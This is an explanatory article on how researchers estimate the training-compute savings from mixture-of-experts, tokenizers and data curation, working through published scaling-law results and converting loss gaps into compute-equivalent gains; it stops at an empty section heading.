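# How much mixture-of-experts, tokenizers and better data have contributed to language model progress: estimates drawn from published papers

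## What does it mean to say that an innovation saves compute?

Large language models are neural networks that generate text by predicting it one piece at a time. In 2012 the best of them struggled to form a coherent sentence. They have improved since then partly because developers train them with vastly more computation, and partly because researchers have found ways to get more out of each unit of computation, such as better network designs or better training text. The usual name for this second source is algorithmic progress. An opinion piece in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls this name "probably a bit of a misnomer" because much of the gain may come from data.

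Researchers usually measure an algorithmic improvement by how much training compute it saves. They have estimated these savings for mixture-of-experts designs, tokenizers and data curation, often by inferring them from results in other people's papers rather than by running new experiments.

### Loss and compute

Pretraining is the first stage in making a language model. A program called a tokenizer splits a large body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical weights inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next.

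The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over a text. A model that typically gives the correct token a probability of 5% has a loss of about 3.0. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 20, which means the model's predictions are roughly as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. If the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.9, perplexity falls from about 20 to about 18.

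Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, training compute is approximately C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the six. Making a prediction takes two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to find out how to adjust the parameters takes another four. The formula leaves out the operations that the attention mechanism uses to compare tokens with one another, but these dominate only when the text a model takes in at once is very long. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) still uses this approximation.

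Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports training many transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and finding that loss follows a power law in compute. A fitted formula like this is called a scaling law. Its exponent was about 0.05, so doubling the compute lowered the loss by only about 3%. Researchers care about saving compute because even a small improvement in loss takes much more of it when nothing else changes.

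How a developer divides compute between parameters and tokens also matters. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) predicted that the compute used for DeepMind's Gopher would have produced a better model with a quarter of the parameters and four times as many tokens. The resulting model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and outperformed Gopher. This led to the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as an empirical calibration that is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. Many developers train smaller models for longer because small models are cheaper to run afterwards.

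### The compute-equivalent gain

Suppose a team trains the 1-billion-parameter model above to a loss of 3.0, then changes its method and reaches the same loss with 700 million parameters and 14 billion tokens. The new run takes 6 × 0.7 × 10⁹ × 1.4 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 5.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about half of the original 1.2 × 10²⁰, so the change has a compute-equivalent gain of about 2×. The model and the dataset each shrank by only 30%, but compute is proportional to the product of their sizes.

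*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "compute-equivalent gain" to compare techniques applied after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, on a common scale. The method holds compute fixed instead of performance. It compares two models trained with the same compute C, one with the technique and one without, and estimates the compute C′ that the plain method would need to match the improved model. The gain is C′/C. In the paper's toy example, the improved model matches an ordinary one trained with five times the compute, so the gain is 5.

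Both models in this recipe should be trained optimally, so that C is the least compute needed to reach that performance. If the baseline has a bad learning rate or a poor split between parameters and tokens, part of the measured gain comes from correcting those faults. For example, Chinchilla beat Gopher with the same compute largely by using a better split.

The gain also depends on which measure of performance the researchers chose. Davidson and colleagues caution that a gain of 5 on one benchmark may be less useful overall than five times the compute, because extra pretraining tends to help on many tasks, while a particular technique may help on only a few.

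In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) use the version that holds performance fixed and divide the baseline's compute by that of the more efficient model. They apply it to results from the paper that introduced the transformer. The best earlier system for translating English into German took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and the basic transformer did better with 3.3 × 10¹⁸. The ratio is 23, which they report as a gain of at least 20×. Because they relied on published figures, they could not control for how well each team had tuned its system or for differences in training data.

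### Three routes to a saving

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, the N in 6ND counts only the parameters each token uses, called active parameters. Each layer of an ordinary, or dense, transformer has an attention part and a feed-forward block, which holds roughly three quarters of the parameters. An MoE model replaces that block with many similar ones, called experts, and adds a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. For example, a dense model with 1 billion parameters might have 750 million in its feed-forward blocks. Replacing each block with eight full-sized experts raises the total to 6.25 billion, but if the router sends each token to one expert, the token still uses only about 1 billion. The activation ratio, the share of experts used per token, is then one eighth. Compute per token barely changes, while the model has far more room to store what it learns. If it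 therefore reaches a target loss with fewer tokens or fewer active parameters, it saves compute. A FLOP count doesn't include the memory needed to hold all 6.25 billion parameters or the communication needed to move tokens between experts.

A tokenizer can save compute by reducing D, the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of adjacent symbols. Their vocabulary had 50,257 entries and turned 96 gigabytes of text, some 16.2 billion words, into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 4.2 bytes per token. Training takes 6N operations per token however much text the token covers. A tokenizer that averaged 5 bytes per token would cut the same text into about 19 billion tokens, so a pass through it would take 16% less compute. That is a real saving only if the model learns as much from each byte as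 before. It may learn more, if the new tokens divide words in more natural places, or less. A bigger vocabulary also makes the model larger, because the output layer needs a row of weights for every entry. In a network 4,096 units wide, 10,000 more entries add about 41 million parameters. A token that covers more text is harder to predict, so loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. To compare models with different tokenizers, researchers divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text and report bits per byte.

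Data curation means extracting, deduplicating, filtering and mixing text to make a better training set. The dataset that Kaplan and colleagues used contained only web pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least 3, on the theory that somebody had found those links worthwhile. Another early curated dataset is C4, a cleaned version of the web snapshots that the non-profit Common Crawl publishes. The cleaning included removing duplicates, computer code and sentences with words from a blocklist (Wollowski, 2025, *Large Language Models*). Training on a token of spam takes the same 6N operations as training on a token of a good encyclopedia article, so a model that sees less spam should need fewer tokens, and therefore less compute, to become equally capable.

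However, loss can be misleading when comparing datasets. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* fitted scaling laws to FineWeb, a large web dataset, and to the more heavily filtered FineWeb-Edu. It estimated that the loss remaining even with unlimited parameters and data would be 1.84 for FineWeb and 1.69 for FineWeb-Edu. Filtering had left text that is easier to predict, and a model tested on easier text gets a lower loss without being any better. A fair comparison needs the same test for every dataset, such as a set of benchmark questions.

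### Savings that grow with scale

Describing a saving with a single figure such as 2× assumes that it is the same for a small training run as for a huge one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares two hypothetical methods that each save a factor of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the scale-invariant method still saves a factor of 2, while the scale-dependent one might save a factor of 1,000.

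If we subtract the irreducible loss, which is the unpredictability in the text that no model can remove, and plot the remaining loss against compute on logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line sloping down. A scale-invariant improvement shifts the whole line to the left without changing its slope, and the horizontal distance between the old and new lines is the compute-equivalent gain. If an improvement makes the line steeper, the distance widens as compute grows, so no single number describes the gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) draws the same distinction for lines that relate a model's capabilities to its compute, and assumes parallel shifts throughout in its main estimate of progress.

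*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain from an innovation as a function of compute, f(C). The new method matches the old one's performance at compute C while using only C/f(C). The paper measures this gain for the switch from LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, to transformers. In its fits, the reducible loss falls as C to the power −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. Setting the two losses equal makes the gain proportional to C to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 times as efficient at 2.5, so an estimate of the gain needs to state the scale it applies to. The models had under 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so any figure for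 large models requires extrapolating far beyond the measurements.

The same researchers found an almost parallel shift when they undid four refinements that transformers had acquired since 2017, including changes to normalization and to how the network encodes word order. The exponent moved only from −0.093 to −0.089, and they treat these refinements as scale-invariant. Taken literally, the two fits still imply that the gain grows by about a tenth with each tenfold increase in compute. This makes little difference over one or two orders of magnitude, but it would double the gain over seven.

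A gain can also depend on scale without a neat change of slope. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated how much compute developers saved by switching from Kaplan and colleagues' recommended allocation of parameters and tokens to Chinchilla's. They found a gain of 1.75× for a model the size of GPT-2, from 2019, and 4× for PaLM, a much larger Google model from 2022.

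### The estimate that others try to break down

That calculation was secondary for Ho and colleagues. They mainly wanted to estimate how fast all the improvements together had been reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Later researchers use the result as the historical estimate to compare their own with.

They ran almost no experiments. From about 200 papers they collected the published perplexities of more than 400 language models on two sets of Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103 and WikiText-2) and on Penn Treebank, an older standard text collection, and they evaluated 25 models themselves. Some 231 models came with enough information to use. To these they fitted a version of the Chinchilla scaling law,

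L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

in which E is the irreducible loss and the other two terms shrink as parameters and data grow. (The version they preferred drops E, which their data could not pin down.) They added a time trend by replacing N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the year of publication, so that a 2020 model behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than an otherwise identical model from 2015. Since compute is proportional to N times D, the two growth rates add up. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8.

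Ho and colleagues compared around 90 variants of the formula by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. In the variant they chose, the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They write that progress of this kind from 2014 to 2023 was equivalent to using about 22,000× more compute, but call this a naive extrapolation. Later papers, including the one by Gundlach and colleagues, quote the same figure for 2012 to 2023. The figure is sensitive to the halving time. Over nine years, a halving time of 8.4 months gives about 7,400×, and one of 7.5 months gives about 22,000×.

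This method uses the publication date as a proxy for everything researchers learned over the period. A 2022 model may do better than the formula would predict for a 2016 model of the same size because of its architecture, its optimizer or its cleaner training text, and the trend combines all these effects. Epoch AI, where most of the team was based, says in its summary that the model "cannot reliably estimate the impact of specific innovations". The team did try to estimate the effect of the transformer by adding a term for transformers to the formula. Using 103 transformers and 127 other models, they estimated a gain of 7.2×, but the confidence interval ran from 3.3× to 45.7×. The effect of an innovation that fewer of the models shared, or that the papers seldom recorded, would be even harder to estimate.

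Data is a particular problem because the method cannot separate the effect of better text from that of algorithms that make better use of the same text. Tokenizers pose a different problem because most models tested on a given benchmark had vocabularies of similar size. When Ho and colleagues added a term for vocabulary size, the halving time hardly changed, to 8.0 months. This supports the overall trend, but it also suggests that the trend provides little information about how much compute better tokenizers save.

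Ho and colleagues conclude that experiments are better suited to measuring how much compute individual innovations save. Gundlach and colleagues, at MIT, ran such experiments where they could, using ablations, which remove or revert one component of a model and measure what is lost. For mixture-of-experts, tokenizers and data, they used results from other papers.

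## How do studies turn published results into compute savings?

Researchers who propose a new method often don't report how much compute it saves. They report a loss, a benchmark score, the model's size or the training time, and readers have to work out the compute-equivalent gain themselves. This is easy if the researchers trained models with the old and new methods to the same loss and measured the compute each used. Otherwise, readers have to estimate the gain from a ratio of parameters or training steps, or use a scaling law to convert a difference in loss into compute.

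### Comparing compute at equal loss

Two training runs rarely end at the same loss, so researchers usually train each method at several sizes and plot a curve of loss against compute. They then pick a loss, use the curves to find the compute each method needs to reach it, and divide the old method's compute by the new method's to get a multiplier. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) defines the multiplier as C_old(ℓ)/C_new(ℓ) for a loss ℓ. *SNOO* (2025), which tests a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training), starts from a compute budget instead. It uses one fitted curve to find the new optimizer's loss at that budget, then a second to find the compute the baseline would need to match that loss.

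Drawing the curves takes some judgement. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) fits its power laws only to runs that set a new record-low loss as compute grows, and excludes one model trained on far too few tokens for its size. The three optimizers it compares have nearly the same exponent, about 0.05, so the saving at one target loss is fairly close to the saving across the whole range. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) joins neighbouring measurements with straight lines instead of fitting a power law, and continues the last segment's slope beyond the largest run. If the new method's best run beats every baseline run, its gain depends on that extension, because no baseline model reached the same loss.

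Holding performance fixed and holding compute fixed give different estimates when the gain depends on scale, as Davidson and colleagues point out. Suppose the gain grows with compute to the power 0.28, like the one Gundlach and colleagues measured between LSTMs and transformers, and the new method matches an old run of 10²⁰ FLOP with half the compute. If the new method gets the full 10²⁰ FLOP, the old one needs 2.6 times as much to match it. Both 2× and 2.6× are correct, but a reader who sees only one of them can't tell which comparison produced it.

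### Ratios of parameters, steps and hours

Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so if two models train on the same number of tokens, the ratio of their parameters is also the ratio of their compute. Sanderson and colleagues used this shortcut for rotary position embeddings, a way of encoding word order. A 65-million-parameter model with rotary embeddings did about as well on language-understanding tests as BERT, an older 110-million-parameter model, after the same 100,000 training steps. Dividing 110 by 65 gives a compute saving of 1.7×. For layer normalization, which rescales the values inside a network to keep training stable, they compared training steps instead. A recurrent network with layer normalization needed about 60% of the usual steps, which gives a saving of 1.67×.

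These ratios are accurate only if everything else in the formula was equal. For example, two models trained for the same number of steps have processed the same number of tokens only if each step covers the same amount of text. Ratios of training time are riskier still, because time also depends on the hardware and how well the code uses it. FlashAttention, a faster way to run the attention calculation on a GPU, cut training time by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 in Sanderson and colleagues' own tests, but it doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, so they put its compute-equivalent gain at 1×.

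Sanderson and colleagues were less strict about mixture-of-experts, for which they give 7–11×. The 7× is the training speedup that Google researchers reported for their Switch Transformer over a dense model with the same FLOP per token. The 11× is the ratio of the GPU hours used to train Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B (30.84 million) to those used for DeepSeek-V3 (2.788 million, on weaker chips), a mixture-of-experts model of similar or better quality. But DeepSeek-V3 also had a new attention design, lower-precision arithmetic and different training data. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge confounders of this kind and call the 7× more reliable. In the same passage they mention a smaller DeepSeek model that matched the dense Llama 2 7B with 40% of the compute, but their range doesn't include the 2.5× gain this would imply.

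### Converting a gap in loss

Suppose researchers trained an old and a new model with the same compute and reported only the two losses. To get a compute-equivalent gain from these, one needs to know how much extra compute the old method would have needed to close the gap. A scaling law gives an answer. If the old method's reducible loss falls as C^(−a), then reducing it to a fraction r of its present value takes

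gain = r^(−1/a)

times the compute. When the new method's reducible loss is 5% lower, r is 0.95. With a = 0.093, which Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their transformers, the gain is 0.95^(−10.75), or about 1.74×. With a = 0.154, which they quote for Chinchilla, it is 0.95^(−6.49), or about 1.40×. The flatter the curve, the more compute it takes to move down it, so the same improvement in loss counts for more. The disagreement grows with the size of the gap. For a 20% reduction the two exponents give 11× and 4.3×.

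Neither exponent is clearly the right one. Gundlach and colleagues note that Chinchilla's developers used a different tokenizer and different data from theirs, and that Porian and colleagues, who used the same tokenizer on slightly different data, found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106. The safest choice is an exponent fitted to the baseline models in the paper that reports the gap, if it includes enough of them to fit one.

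The estimated compute saving also depends on the irreducible loss. Suppose the total loss falls from 3.000 to 2.945, a drop of less than 2%. Gundlach and colleagues set the irreducible loss at 1.9, so the reducible part falls from 1.100 to 1.045, which is the 5% of the example above. Chinchilla's published fit has an irreducible loss of 1.69, so the reducible part falls by 4.2%, and with Chinchilla's exponent the gain is 1.32× rather than 1.74×. Some researchers assume no irreducible loss because their data can't determine it, and their exponents are lower to compensate. One example is the exponent of 0.05 in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction*, which gives 1.45× when applied to the total loss. Combining an exponent from one fit with an irreducible loss from another can give a very misleading estimate. For example, treating a 5% fall in the total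 loss, from 3.00 to 2.85, as a 5% fall in the reducible loss would give 1.74×, where Gundlach and colleagues' fit implies 4.8×.

*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) compares three ways of redesigning the connections that carry information between the layers of a transformer. At the largest size tested, they lowered training loss by 1.6%, 1.8% and 2.7% relative to an ordinary transformer. Averaged over four sizes, the compute gains were 1.30×, 1.35× and 1.58×. A difference of about one percentage point in loss reduction separates the 1.30× gain from the 1.58× gain, which saves more than a third of the compute. A slightly wrong learning rate in the baseline could easily produce a gap of that size by itself, and readers usually can't check for this from a published table.

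### Earlier attempts to compile gains from papers

Davidson and colleagues were the first to convert published results into compute savings systematically. They estimated gains for 14 techniques that developers apply after pretraining, running no experiments and taking each estimate from a single paper. They mainly looked for a small model with the technique that outperformed a larger one without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the gain. For example, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, plus a second model that picked the best of 100 attempted answers, beat the 175-billion-parameter version at school mathematics problems. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the larger model had used 26 times as much training compute, so the gain was above 26×. If the small model fell just short of the large one, they used the ratio as a rough estimate. If a paper covered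 at least three sizes of model without the technique, they could fit a curve to those results and extrapolate.

The extrapolations sometimes failed badly. Minerva was a Google model given extra training on scientific text with the mathematical notation left intact. On a set of hard mathematics problems, its 8-billion-parameter version beat a 540-billion-parameter model without the extra training, which puts the compute gain above 67×. Extending a straight line through the scores of the models without the extra training gave an estimate of 1,700×, or 1.2 million× when Minerva also took a majority vote among many attempts. Davidson and colleagues call some of these figures "implausibly high" and suspect that the line doesn't describe how scores rise with compute.

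Davidson and colleagues also used two sources to estimate the gain from prompting a model to reason step by step. The first gave a gain of more than 9× on many benchmarks. The second gave between 1.2× and 2× on seven of eight tests, and the eighth result was meaningless because the larger model had done worse than the smaller one. They attribute the difference partly to the second source's tests, most of which involved less mathematics, and partly to the first source's largest model, which was trained on too little text for its size and so would make any technique compared with it look better.

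They also kept the highest gain among all the comparisons a benchmark allowed. This makes sense for lower bounds, because the highest is the most informative, but it biases point estimates upwards. They warn that researchers may report the benchmarks on which their technique does best, and are more likely to include a bigger baseline model when that comparison makes the technique look good. People who propose a new architecture or release a new dataset presumably have the same incentive.

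Sanderson and colleagues provide a rare experimental check on estimates from the literature. They trained small models similar to GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each and measured how soon each variant reached the baseline's final loss. A gain below 1× means the variant needed more compute than the baseline.

| Innovation | Estimate from papers | Measured, 50M model | Measured, 110M model |
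|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary embeddings | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalization | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| FlashAttention | 1× | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Multi-query attention | about 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Mixture-of-experts | 7–11× | not tested | not tested |

The first three estimates are fairly accurate. The one for sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, is off by a factor of at least five. Sanderson and colleagues attribute this to sparse attention being "compute-dependent", meaning that it helps only in larger training runs. That may be true, but part of the published gain was a ratio of running times, and their models were too small to test whether sparse attention helps at larger scale. The measurements also have problems. In the 110-million-parameter models, sparse attention ended with a clearly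 lower loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542), which by their definition should have given a gain of at least 1×.

Sanderson and colleagues didn't test mixture-of-experts, despite its high estimate. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, explains that the team chose innovations it had the resources to implement, which ruled out a full mixture-of-experts model. The team also used the literature to classify innovations. If a design appeared only in the largest models, the team took this as a sign, though a weak one, that its benefits depend on compute.

 

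A design's popularity among large models is evidence that it is useful at that scale, but not of how much training compute it saves. Developers of large models adopted multi-query attention, for example, mainly because it saves memory when a model is in use.

### What the MIT team measured and what it borrowed

Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, or roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per run. They changed one component at a time, tried at least three learning rates for each variant, and compared how much compute the variants needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached. Models with that loss are very weak, since it corresponds to a perplexity of 200.

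The largest gain, 1.87×, came from normalizing values before each block of the network instead of after it. Switching to the AdamW optimizer from an older one, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, gave a gain of 1.67×. Rotary embeddings gave 1.44× over the original way of encoding word order, and SwiGLU, a newer activation function, gave 1.17×. Different schedules for lowering the learning rate during training changed the result by less than 5%.

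To compare transformers with LSTMs, they trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million. They used 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual number, so that no run would stop before reaching its most efficient point. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. Their total also includes the gain from switching to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and tokens, which they estimated without training any models. They put the model sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had recommended into Chinchilla's published loss formula and calculated how much compute the recommendation wasted, so this part is, strictly speaking, also a literature-based estimate.

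They give practical reasons for not testing the other three innovations. A mixture-of-experts model has to learn which expert should receive each token while spreading tokens about evenly among the experts, which is difficult to set up and measure at small scale. Their models were also very small. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a network 64 units wide needs 3.2 million parameters for its vocabulary table, which would leave very little of a 3.6-million-parameter model to divide into experts.

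Gundlach and colleagues left out tokenizers and data because perplexity isn't comparable across different tokenizers or datasets. Bits per byte would have solved this for tokenizers, but the study measures loss per token with a single tokenizer. For data, they add that developers of the largest models need so much text that they may have to accept some of lower quality, which makes it hard to extrapolate from small datasets.

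One study estimated that mixture-of-experts gives a gain of at most 2×, based on five papers whose results ranged from similar scaling behaviour to larger gains without a controlled comparison. For tokenizers, it used 1.68×, from a paper in which an inefficient tokenizer raised training costs by up to 68%. For data, it used at most 3×, because most older web datasets in one large comparison were within a factor of three of each other.

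Gundlach and colleagues call their figures for mixture-of-experts and tokenizers "conservative bounds". They wanted to show that known innovations explain little of the historical estimate at small scale, and high figures are conservative for that purpose. If generous figures leave most of the progress unexplained, more accurate ones would leave even more of it unexplained. But an upper bound of 2× isn't evidence that the gain is 2×, and it isn't conservative if the real gain is larger for large models.

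### How the three figures enter the totals

At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues found that a modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. They multiply this by all three borrowed figures:

7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76.

They round the tokenizer figure down from 1.68 to 1.6. This makes little difference to the overall product, which would otherwise be 80, but it does affect the abstract's claim that innovations outside the ablations account for less than 10×. The three figures multiply to 9.6 with 1.6 and to 10.1 with 1.68. The 7.9 is somewhat uncertain. It comes from the fitted curves, and individual training runs give 5.9×, which would lower the overall product to 57. All of these totals are far below the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues estimated, which is 290 times the 76× total.

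The 76× is the product of 9.6× from the borrowed figures and 7.9× from the experiments. The borrowed figures play a much smaller part in the main total of 3,360×, which covers progress between 2012 and 2023 at a 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. That total has three factors. Switching from LSTMs to transformers contributes 352×, extrapolated from the small models to roughly 100,000 times as much compute. Switching to Chinchilla's balance contributes 3.7×, and scale-invariant innovations contribute 2.6×.

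Of the three borrowed figures, only the 2× for mixture-of-experts is included in the 3,360× total, where it makes up most of the 2.6×. Without it, 1.3× remains, close to the 1.33× that Gundlach and colleagues measured when they reverted four refinements of the transformer together. They left out tokenizers because of the uncertainty and the lack of standardized historical comparisons, and they mention both tokenizers and data selection as possible reasons why their total falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5. Multiplying in the figures for tokenizers and data selection would raise the total to about 16,000× and remove most of the shortfall. The small-scale total of 76× includes all three figures, so it doesn't cover the same innovations as the 3,360×. With mixture-of-experts alone, the small-scale total would be 16×.

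The 2× gain also affects another of their results. They describe a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models and estimate how fast algorithms appear to improve. Efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against dense transformers. They are right that the choice of baseline matters, but they find no growth against dense transformers because they assumed a constant gain of 2×. If the gain grows with compute, as Forethought argues from later papers, efficiency would rise against dense transformers too.

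The same research has also produced other totals. In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Gundlach and colleagues give 6,930× for the period to 2023, about twice the current figure. Forethought quotes 21,400×, from a version that extrapolates to 2025. MIT FutureTech's *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, a summary by the lab behind the study, also uses 2025 as its end date, with a training budget of 2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 15 times the one for 2023. Since most of the estimated gain depends on scale, a later end date raises the total even without new inventions in between.

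The individual figures change as other people reuse them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) starts with the 2× figure for mixture-of-experts, then raises it to 3× because a commenter pointed out that DeepSeek-V3's version has refinements the MIT team didn't discuss. Its author, who says the post was written quickly and is outside their expertise, also doubts that the 68% reflects any real improvement in tokenizers.

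## Do the cited papers support a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts?

The cited papers support a gain of about 2×, but they don't support treating 2× as an upper limit. Gundlach and colleagues base their figure on five papers, and only two of these compare mixture-of-experts (MoE) and dense language models under controlled training compute. The results of those two papers convert to compute savings of about 1.4× to 2.4×, depending on model size and expert design. Of the other three papers, one is about image recognition, one reports larger gains from a looser comparison, and one gives no multiplier.

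### What has to be equal

An MoE model's training compute depends on its active parameters, not its total size. An MoE model with the same total size as a dense model has fewer active parameters, so it uses less compute when trained on the same number of tokens. Researchers therefore can't match size, tokens and compute all at once, and which ones they match can determine which design performs better.

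Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, trained enough models to show this within one study. They compared dense models of about 6.5 billion parameters with MoE models of the same total size that used about 20% of their parameters for each token (the paper's "activation rate" is this share of parameters, not a share of experts). Scores are in bits per character, which is similar to bits per byte, and lower is better. When both designs trained on 130 billion tokens, the dense model scored better, with 0.4594 against 0.4703, but used 4.7 times as much compute. When both used 2.86 × 10²¹ FLOP, the MoE model scored better, with 0.4543 against 0.4736.

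A developer who is short of text should care about the comparison at equal tokens. A compute-equivalent gain, however, depends only on compute and performance, so each design should use whatever model size and amount of text suit it best. Requiring equal total parameters restricts that choice and probably understates the gain, because the main attraction of MoE is that extra parameters add almost no compute.

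Another common method is to match active parameters and tokens. This matches compute, but it can give the dense model a bad split between parameters and tokens. Researchers can also match running time, which can give a different answer from matching compute.

### The image-recognition result

In *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on about 305 million labelled images. They started from Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, much as a language model processes tokens. They put 32 experts in some of the feed-forward blocks, and most of their models used two experts per patch.

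"Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts" reports in its abstract that its model matches the best existing networks with as little as half the compute at inference, when the trained model is used. Its results tables give the training compute. The largest dense model took 4,276 exaFLOP (4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP) to train. A smaller network with experts in every second block did slightly better on the training task using 2,177 exaFLOP. The ratio is 1.96, which is presumably the gain that Gundlach and colleagues describe as slightly less than 2×. A version with experts in only two blocks matched the dense model using 1,666 exaFLOP, a gain of 2.6×.

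The saving is much smaller on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, after further training on its images. There the large dense model reached 88.08% accuracy and the two MoE models 87.41% and 87.54%. The next smaller dense model reached 87.12% with 1,573 exaFLOP. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute between the two dense models, a dense model would need about 2,130 exaFLOP to reach 87.41%. By this measure, the model with experts in every second block saved no compute, and the one with experts in two blocks reduced compute by a factor of about 1.5. The accuracy differences are a few tenths of a percentage point, and Riquelme and colleagues suspect they could have tuned the further training better for MoE models.

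They also report a lower gain for training, about 1.25×. Using a routing method that lets the network skip the least useful patches, they matched the performance of dense models with about 20% less training compute.

These numbers measure gains in image classification, not language modeling. The larger networks trained on every image 14 times and learned to assign labels, and a classifier can ignore much of an image as background. A language model has to predict every token, and it usually trains on each text once or a few times. The study shows that MoE can save training compute in a transformer, but I would not expect the same multiplier for text.

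### Language models at equal compute

He (2024), in *Mixture of A Million Experts*, made the kind of comparison the MIT estimate needs, although on a small scale. For each design, at budgets of 6 × 10¹⁸ and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, He trained models of a range of sizes, adjusting the number of tokens to keep compute fixed, and then compared the best model of each design.

One design was a standard MoE with 128 experts, each as large as the feed-forward block the MoE replaced. Another was PEER (parameter efficient expert retrieval), which has more than a million experts, each with a single hidden neuron, and uses 128 of them per token. Scoring a million experts for every token would take far too much compute, so PEER gives each expert a key made of two halves, each taken from its own list of 1,024 entries. The router scores both lists, keeps the best 16 entries from each, and looks for the best experts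 among the 256 combinations. It does this eight times per token with different queries.

The results are perplexities on C4, the cleaned web dataset:

| Design | 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 23.84 | 18.31 |
| Standard MoE | 21.41 | 17.12 |
| PEER | 20.63 | 16.45 |

We can use the two dense results to convert these into compute gains. The dense model's loss (the logarithm of perplexity) fell from 3.17 at the smaller budget to 2.91 at the larger. The standard MoE reached 3.06 at the smaller budget, which achieves about 41% of that drop. Moving 41% of the way from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a logarithmic scale gives about 9.8 × 10¹⁸, so the standard MoE's gain is 1.6×. The same calculation gives 1.9× for PEER.

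At the larger budget, both expert designs beat every dense run, so estimating the gain means extending the dense line past its measured runs. This gives about 1.4× for the standard MoE and 1.6× for PEER. Both estimates are probably too low, because loss curves flatten as compute grows. The two budgets are too close together to show whether the gain is shrinking.

Gundlach and colleagues say these comparisons suggest a gain of substantially less than 2×. That is fair for the standard MoE but not for PEER. The gain also depends on the test text. On the Pile, which is more varied, the same calculation at the smaller budget gives only 1.2× for the standard MoE and 2.8× for PEER. On Lambada, another test set, the standard MoE did worse than the dense model at the larger budget.

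These figures also need care because each MoE or PEER model had experts in only the middle block. In a 12-block transformer, the other 11 stayed dense. Replacing more blocks might well save more compute, but the saving wouldn't simply multiply. Riquelme and colleagues found that using experts in fewer blocks usually made little difference to quality.

The gain depended heavily on the number of experts. In He's experiments, reducing PEER's pool from about a million experts to 16,384, with the same number active per token, raised perplexity from 20.64 to 23.47. That lowers the gain over the dense model from 1.9× to less than 1.1×. A single multiplier for MoE therefore has to assume a number of experts, which developers have changed a lot over time.

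### A larger test with a fixed total size

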